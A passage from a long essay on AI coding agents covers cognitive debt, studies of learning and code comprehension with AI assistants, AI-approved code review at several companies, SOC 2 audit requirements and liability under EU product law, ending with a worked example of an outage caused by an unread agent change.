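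Practitioners elsewhere report similar problems. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis et al., 2026) reviews 76 articles, posts and other informal sources by practitioners, which mention harder maintenance and a loss of expertise and shared knowledge. The paper also calls for ways to measure understanding, because hardly any exist so far.

One warning sign of debt that Storey considers reliable is when someone makes a change expecting one result and sees another. A team could measure this easily by asking engineers to write down what a change will do before they run it, then counting how often they are wrong. If the share of wrong predictions about the checkout rose from 10% to 30% over six months, the team would know that it understood the checkout less well than before, even if no customer had noticed a fault.

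Geoffrey Litt gives a reason for understanding code that is unrelated to faults. In a talk that Willison attended in July 2026, Litt told programmers to "understand to participate". He argued that people need a rich set of concepts to think creatively about a project, and that without them they can contribute little to its direction. For example, the checkout might already record which email each discount code came from. Someone who knows this is more likely to think of showing the shop's owner which emails sell the most, an idea that an agent waiting for instructions won't suggest.

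### Slowness as protection

In the widely read essay *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, Mario Zechner (2026), who created the agent framework Pi, argues that people limit damage simply by being slow. A programmer can add only so many small flaws to a codebase in a day. When the flaws become painful, the programmer fixes them and usually learns not to repeat them. Agents keep making the same error unless someone notices it and writes an instruction against it.

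Agents also tend to make decisions after seeing only part of the system. The larger the codebase, the less of the relevant code their searches find, so they duplicate existing functions, which makes later searches harder. Zechner argues that by the time people notice the problems, the agents can't repair the code either, and that two people with agents can reach this point within weeks.

He says no person could write 20,000 lines of code in a few hours. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer would need forty hours, a full working week, to read that afternoon's output. Better models don't necessarily solve the problem. If they make half as many mistakes per line but write four times as much code, the codebase gains twice as many mistakes.

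Zechner says his evidence is anecdotal. The background clean-up by agents at OpenAI is a partial counterexample, because agents there speed up the repairs as well as the damage. But the clean-up works only for patterns that somebody has already recognised as bad.

For now, Zechner advises programmers to limit how much code their agents write each day to what they can review, and to write by hand whatever defines the system, such as its architecture. He is happy to delegate tasks that don't require knowledge of the whole system, tasks whose results the agent can check itself, or tasks on which nobody's life or income depends, as long as a person makes the final check. Willison agrees with Zechner about the problem but isn't convinced that writing code by hand is the best solution.

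### Learning a new library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on whether AI interferes with learning. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in its fellows programme. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

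The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need when an agent gets stuck. The assistant saved only about two minutes on average (23 minutes with it and 25 without), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

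Shen and Tamkin think that people without the assistant learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own. They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people who had the assistant into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
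| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and solved the errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the other twelve about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. So using the assistant didn't by itself prevent anyone from learning. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been more curious or able to begin with. To find out whether the questions caused the higher scores, researchers would have to assign the approaches at random.

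The experiment used a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more, because people using them spend less time working out what to ask.

### Knowing one's own code

A programmer who learns Trio can use that skill in another job. Knowing why a company's checkout applies discount codes in a certain order is useful only for that system. The company can hire someone who already knows Trio, but nobody outside the company knows its checkout. An expert can also lose track of their own system within weeks while still remembering how to program.

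Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, measured this second kind of knowledge. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Nobody knew that a test on their own code would follow:

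| Question about the student's own code | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these named parts does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is in it? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give the right answer to the second question half the time, so the agent group could barely recognise its own code. That may not matter much in practice, but not knowing what a snippet is for could. The last row is more favourable to delegation. The researchers suggest these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents still understand how the website behaves even if they don't know the code.

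Every student then had twenty minutes to add three features with only the chatbot. The agent group scored about 4 percentage points higher, although the 95% interval runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. If losing understanding means losing control, that group should have done worse. Balepur and colleagues estimate that better starting code raised the agent group's score by about 18 points and weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. These estimates are less certain than the overall result because students were not randomly assigned different levels of understanding. A small game may also be the kind of program where good code can make up for poor understanding.

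Careful review helped only partly. Seven students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time scored 78% on comprehension, compared with 62% for six who accepted them by sending the next prompt. The first group also knew more about web programming beforehand, and still scored below the chatbot group's average.

Oertel and colleagues found a smaller loss. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academic staff and professional developers, wrote one short piece of code by hand, wrote another with a chat assistant, and only read the task description for a third. The experimenter then planted faults in the two pieces they had written and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked them to find the faults.

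| Code | Faults found | Adjusted time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the assistant | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

On the adjusted times, working with the assistant gave people about five-sixths of the advantage of writing the code themselves. The assistant saved them about ten minutes of programming, and searching the resulting code took only half a minute longer, so they could have searched it about twenty times before using up the time saved. But they also missed more faults, and a missed fault may waste far more than half a minute.

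The average combines people who worked in different ways, and those who copied the task description into the chat and used the code it returned took longer to find faults later. The test may also have measured memory as much as understanding, since participants said they found 59% of the faults in their handwritten code by remembering the original.

Other results are mixed. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. In *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026), AI helped people with a medium understanding of a system complete changes that similar people without it could not, but they still struggled to build accurate mental models and to debug. Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that with AI they had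 less control over design and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do, but that finding and fixing bugs was practically unchanged.

Few experiments have examined how people check an agent's work. In one, described in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), experienced developers used an agent to add features to a codebase they didn't know. The types of developer who most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time testing it themselves. They may have been sensibly saving effort, but anything the agent misunderstood could then get past both its check and theirs.

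### Whether expertise still helps

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that novices do less well with agents than experts do, which is evidence that agents don't make human understanding unnecessary. The company had a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. It then compared sessions with the same kind of work, similar value and similar users. A session counted as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests.

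Novices' sessions were verified successes 15% of the time, versus 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the verified success rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices gave up without getting any code in 19% of troubled sessions, and everyone else in 5–7%. Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, so users needed only a working knowledge of the subject to get most of it.

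Users benefited mainly from understanding the problem. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must apply counts as an expert, even if they have never written Python. This fits the typical division of work, in which users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The study therefore supports the claim that directing an agent takes understanding, but not that it takes knowledge of the code.

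The ratings are also somewhat circular. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and it rated success from the same transcript, so a user whose session went well for other reasons may have looked more expert. Anthropic also does not know what happened after the session, when someone may have had to maintain the code.

### Compilers and libraries

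One objection to the argument is that programmers have for decades relied on code they don't understand. They almost never read the machine instructions that a compiler produces, and they install libraries without reading their code. Agents might just add another layer of such code.

A compiler starts from code that already determines what the program should do, while a request in English leaves many decisions open. For example, "Ignore spaces before and after the discount code" doesn't specify whether a tab counts as a space, or what should happen if a customer types only spaces. The agent has to choose, and its choice may appear only in the code. Osmani notes that two engineers who build from the same specification will produce systems that behave differently in many visible ways. Agents' output also varies from run to run, unlike a compiler's, but this often-cited difference matters less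 because an agent that always gave the same answer would still have made choices nobody knew about.

Libraries are a better comparison, and Storey agrees that developers have long used libraries they didn't fully understand. But someone else usually does understand a popular library, and thousands of other users will probably run into its bugs first. The shop's checkout has no outside maintainers, and only the shop uses it. The objection shows that a team can safely build on code none of its members understand, at least if someone else does and the code has a clear boundary. An agent could perhaps act as the outside maintainer, but only if it could reliably explain why the code was written the way it was.

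### Explanations on demand

Agents can also read a codebase in minutes and explain any part of it, so people could wait to learn how something works until they need to know. Shen and Tamkin's results partly support this, because the people who asked for explanations learned about as much as those who worked without AI.

Those people asked their questions while they worked, though, not months later during a failure. Someone with no model of the system may also not realise there is anything to ask, or be unable to tell when an explanation is wrong. An agent can work out from the code that the checkout rejects discount codes from wholesale customers, but if nobody recorded the reason, it can only guess whether this was a legal requirement or a mistake.

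Storey warns teams against having AI write explanations that nobody studies, because the documents make the team appear to understand the system. Her tool, presented in *Cognitive Tours* (2026), guides people through a system's user needs, design decisions, code and tests. AI suggests stops on the tour and checks for outdated ones, but people decide what matters and write the story. Elezea's *We Should Be More Tired Than the Model* (2026) quotes similar advice from the programmer Nolan Lawson, who tells authors to question the agent about how a pull request works and how it might fail until they understand all of it. This makes the explanation part of the work, but also slows the work somewhat.

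### Code that nobody needs to understand

A narrower objection is that the argument applies only to some code. Willison writes that it often doesn't matter if he loses track of simple code, such as code that fetches and displays data, because he can guess how it works by trying it. But losing track of a program's core makes it harder to plan new features.

A team can estimate which parts of its software are worth studying. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer needs ten hours to learn the checkout properly, which costs $1,000. Each year there is a 20% chance that the checkout fails in a way the agents can't fix, and an engineer who knows it would end the failure 50 minutes sooner. If the shop loses $500 a minute while customers can't pay, learning the checkout saves an expected 0.2 × 50 × $500, or $5,000 a year. Spending the same ten hours on a page that shows the office lunch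 menu, where a failure costs perhaps $1 a minute, would save $10 a year.

If better agents reduced the chance of such a failure from 20% to 2%, studying the checkout would save only $500 a year, so it would no longer pay for itself on these grounds. The engineers would also get less practice, as Bainbridge predicted, so they might need more than ten hours to be ready.

Shared conventions can reduce the study needed. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports that developers could understand code they hadn't written if it followed conventions they knew. This works only if the agent follows the conventions, so the paper recommends tools that separate the familiar parts of a change from the new ones and direct reviewers to the new ones.

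Somebody still has to know the system well enough to decide which parts people can ignore. If an agent reuses the lunch page's login code in the checkout, somebody should then understand that code, even if nobody needed to before.

### Steering instead of reading

When junior programmers asked the PyTorch developer Edward Yang how to get better at reading the code agents write, he told them to focus on steering the agent instead. In *Read Less, Steer More*, he advises anyone who wants to understand every line to treat the agent as a very fast typist, telling it exactly how the code should look and making it justify anything that seems odd. The code is then easy to read because it is close to what they would have written themselves.

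Yang wants beginners to spend some time approving every edit by hand, and he thinks people who work out a design by typing should keep typing, at least at first. So his post is not an argument against understanding, despite its title. The experiments are consistent with his advice. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who told the agent which code to write scored 74% on comprehension, compared with 65% for those who copied the task description into the prompt. The two groups had about the same background knowledge.

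Software factories go further and rely only on specifications and tests, which miss problems nobody thought of. Osmani gives the example of an app in which an item becomes completely transparent while the user drags it.

Karpathy ran into a more serious problem of this kind, as Dubach recounts. An agent building an app for him matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, which failed when someone paid with one address and logged in with another. A person could have caught this without reading any code by asking how the app knew who had paid. Someone who had built a payment system before would easily think to ask that, and an engineer who steers as closely as Yang recommends would probably have settled it before the agent began. But nobody can steer thirty agents that closely overnight, so Yang's method gives up much of the speed that led teams to stop reading code.

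## Responsibility for changes no person has read

When an app loses track of who has paid, as Karpathy's did, someone has to refund the customers and explain the mistake, whether or not anyone read the code. Under the old process, a pull request listed two people who could do that, its author and its reviewer. Automatic approval removes the reviewer, and if an agent wrote the code, the author may know little about it.

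### What a reviewer's signature combined

When a colleague approved the discount-code fix, the company got evidence that someone had checked it, a person who was responsible for the result and, usually, someone who could explain the change later. One person's reading provided all three, so companies rarely had to ask which ones they needed.

An automatic approval can supply the evidence but not a person who answers for the result, because a company can't discipline a model and a customer can't sue one. Vercel's classifier does record why it rated a change low-risk, but those reasons don't explain why the code works the way it does. If someone asks a model about the code a year later, the model has to guess at any reason nobody recorded.

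More than half of Vercel's human approvals came without a comment, so approval often involved less scrutiny than it suggested. A reviewer who approved a change in under five minutes may be no better at explaining it a year later than someone who never saw it.

### Whether auditors require a human reviewer

Companies that sell online services often need a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines their controls over matters such as security. SOC 2 does not require a colleague to approve every pull request, but many companies use this rule to meet the part about code changes.

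Vercel argues that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process for authorising, documenting, testing and approving changes, "not specifically manual peer review". The company's head of governance, risk and compliance helped design the system, and every pull request now gets a written risk assessment. Intercom makes the same argument. It logs the review comments, decision, test results and merge for each AI-approved change, and it consulted its auditor, Schellman, before expanding the system.

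The standard mostly supports them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the SOC 2 criteria, including CC8.1, which covers code changes. Hicomply's *SOC 2 Controls CC8* (2023), a summary by a compliance-software company, says CC8.1 requires a company to authorise, design, document, test, approve and implement changes, but does not say that a person must approve them. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) states that applying the criteria requires judgment. The company chooses its own controls, and the auditor examines those controls. A company whose policy promises human review of every change will therefore break its own rule the first time an agent merges one alone.

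A 2022 revision of the SOC 2 guidance is harder for Vercel and Intercom to satisfy. It left the criteria unchanged but updated the "points of focus" that help companies apply them (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, one of these is separating duties so that no one can approve or test their own work. Points of focus are considerations, not criteria (AAFCPAs, 2023), so a company can depart from one with good reason. An auditor could still ask whether an AI reviewer is approving its own work when the same model wrote the code.

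Whether a coding agent and a reviewing agent are separate enough depends on what the separation is for. One purpose is to stop a dishonest employee from getting a harmful change through alone. Giving the agents separate accounts doesn't achieve that if the engineer who directs the coding agent can also edit the reviewer's instructions. *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, published by ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, describes requiring another administrator to approve important changes to the rules that protect a code repository. A company could protect its AI reviewer's instructions in the same way. Separation also helps to catch honest mistakes, but a reviewing agent adds little if it has the same blind spots as the coding agent.

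Practice is unsettled. *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on a forum run by the compliance-software company Vanta, asks whether anyone has passed a SOC 2 audit without human approvers for some changes, and how to stop Vanta's automatic test from flagging every such merge as a failure. Vercel says it stayed compliant throughout its trial, and Intercom says it worked with Schellman to confirm that its process qualifies, but neither company quotes an auditor's conclusion.

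A fuller record doesn't necessarily mean a change was checked better. Vercel's assessment records why a change seemed safe to merge unread, not whether someone tested that it worked. An auditor can also find that a company followed its process every time, even if the process lets bugs through.

Meta is more cautious, and RADAR leaves code covered by SOX, the financial-reporting law, to people. Adams and colleagues say such exclusions protect areas where "constraints require human judgment". They don't say that SOX requires a human reviewer, and Meta may have chosen to be stricter than the law. It has good reason to be strict, because SOX makes a company's chief executive and finance chief personally certify its financial reports, so they have more to lose from an unread change than someone who approves a routine interface change.

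### What Stanford Law School found missing

Stanford Law School's analysis of StrongDM's software factory warns that the AI that writes the code and the AI that judges it may share blind spots. It also asks who is liable if an error that no human saw lets an intruder past the security software: the three engineers who designed the factory, the AI company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. It argues that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work.

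Telling customers how the software was made may not help them. The satisfaction score has no agreed standard, and no audit method covers software that agents built and tested against simulated services.

Contracts haven't changed either: vendors have sold software "AS IS" for decades, with clauses that disclaim warranties and limit what they pay if it fails, and they now attach the same clauses to code that nobody has read. Stanford Law School suggests that a vendor confident enough to drop human review could offer a warranty based on its scenarios or on how closely its simulated services match the real ones. It knew of no vendor that had done so as of February 2026. Insurers had no category for such software, and investors would have seen the warranty as an unnecessary risk.

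The point about contracts is the strongest of these, although software licensed "AS IS" never came with a promise that anyone had read the code. The claim that no legal framework is ready for software factories is too broad, because new European Union rules make the seller liable for some kinds of harm regardless of how it produced the software.

### What EU law says about defective software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December, and companies are normally bound only by that national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported less than four months before the deadline that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into law and another twelve states had drafts.

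The directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Whether an engineer reviewed the code therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the company is liable.

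A company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew. If a competent reader could have found the flaw, it is no defence that no one read the change. The company also stays liable for defects that its later updates introduce, and it can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

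However, only individuals can use these rights, not companies, and they can claim only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't count. StrongDM's business customers would therefore have to rely mainly on their contracts, and Stanford Law School's complaint is strongest when applied to those contracts.

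The rules on evidence give a company reason to have someone who can explain its code. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in an easily understood form. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The company can rebut that presumption only if it can show how its software behaved. Detailed approval logs would help, unless they record that the AI reviewer identified the danger and approved the change anyway.

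The directive probably does not cover the company that made the coding agent. It makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, but an agent is a tool for producing software and not usually part of the finished product. The directive also classes "the mere source code of software" as information, not a product. The company that sells the software is liable either way, even for a free open-source component that an agent chose.

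From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will set security requirements for the planning, design, development and maintenance of hardware and software products, as Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* describes. The Act applies without national legislation. It doesn't cover compensation, but a breach could still help an injured customer, because a court hearing a liability claim must presume a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage that occurred.

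The Act's reporting duty already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a 24-hour deadline according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) explains that the duty covers even products the manufacturer no longer supports, but depends on what the manufacturer knows. If an agent monitoring the logs detects an attack early on Saturday and no person reads its message until Monday, a regulator might have to decide whether the company knew on Saturday. A company that leaves monitoring to agents should therefore have them wake somebody up.

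### Who answers for an outage

Intercom responds to worries about responsibility by saying that "the human who ships the code remains accountable for the outcome". It expects that engineer to watch the change go live, monitor how it behaves and be ready to roll it back.

Suppose the online shop rents its checkout from a software supplier for $2,000 a month. An engineer at the supplier asks an agent to delete unused settings. The agent deletes one that a holiday-sale feature in a separate codebase still reads. The tests pass, and an AI reviewer rates the change low-risk and approves it. The engineer watches the release for half an hour and sees nothing wrong. Six weeks later the sale begins, and the checkout is down for three hours, losing the shop $90,000 at $500 a minute.

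| | Could have known of the flaw | Could have stopped the change | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who asked for the clean-up | Only by searching the other codebase | Yes, by asking for a human review | Nothing, though it may hurt their career |
| Colleague who built the sale feature | Yes | Only if someone had shown them the change | Nothing |
| Manager who set the approval rules | Knew that the AI reviewer saw only one codebase | Yes, by requiring a wider search before deletions | Nothing, though it may hurt their career |
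| Supplier | Only through its staff and tools | Yes | Whatever the contract requires |
| Developer of the AI model | No | No | Probably nothing |
| Shop | No | No | The rest |

If the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees, the shop recovers at most $24,000 and bears the other $66,000. The shop can't claim under the directive, because it is a company and lost only sales. If the shop also printed family photos and the same flaw had erased its customers' only copies, those customers could claim compensation for their material losses without proving that anyone was careless, whatever the contract said.

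Under Intercom's rule, the engineer is responsible. The engineer could have asked for a human review but had no reason to think the change needed one. The colleague who knew about the setting never saw the pull request. Mandatory review might have sent it to that colleague, or to someone else who would have approved it without comment. The manager had the best chance of preventing the outage, because the manager could have set one rule about deletions that covered this change and every similar one.

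Intercom points out that people had reviewed and approved all the product changes that caused its past outages. That had to be true if people approved every change, and it doesn't show how many outages the reviewers prevented.

### When a named person adds protection

Holding someone accountable can make them more careful before a merge and quicker to repair any damage afterwards, but only if they have enough time and knowledge to act. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer opened about 44 pull requests a month. Checking each for half an hour would take 22 hours a month, which is a lot but possible. Meta lets some runbooks merge as many as 2,000 changes a day. At one minute per change, a person would need more than 33 hours to review a day's changes, so putting their name on every change wouldn't make any of them safer. They could reasonably be responsible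 for the runbook as a whole, by watching how often engineers revert its changes and pausing it when something goes wrong.

The time of a merge also affects how quickly its author can respond to a fault. At Intercom a merged change reaches customers in 12 minutes on average, so its author is probably still at work when an obvious fault appears. After Vercel dropped mandatory review for low-risk changes, its busiest period for merging moved from 2–4 pm to 6–10 pm, and the share of merges at weekends rose by 6.3 percentage points. An engineer who merges a change at 10 pm and goes to bed is still accountable for it, but can't roll it back until someone wakes them.

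Naming someone as responsible for a change can be of some use even if that person can't judge the code, because colleagues know whom to call and that person can order a rollback. An on-call engineer can fill the same role without being named on the change. Naming someone can also do harm if managers or auditors take the name as evidence that someone checked the code. After a failure, the company may blame the named engineer and leave the approval rules unchanged.

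The supplier would be better protected if it held the engineer responsible for whether the clean-up was a sensible request, and the manager responsible for which changes can merge unread. The manager could then take a test copy, delete a few settings that are still in use, and check whether the AI reviewer flags the deletions. This takes an afternoon and can be done before the sale begins.
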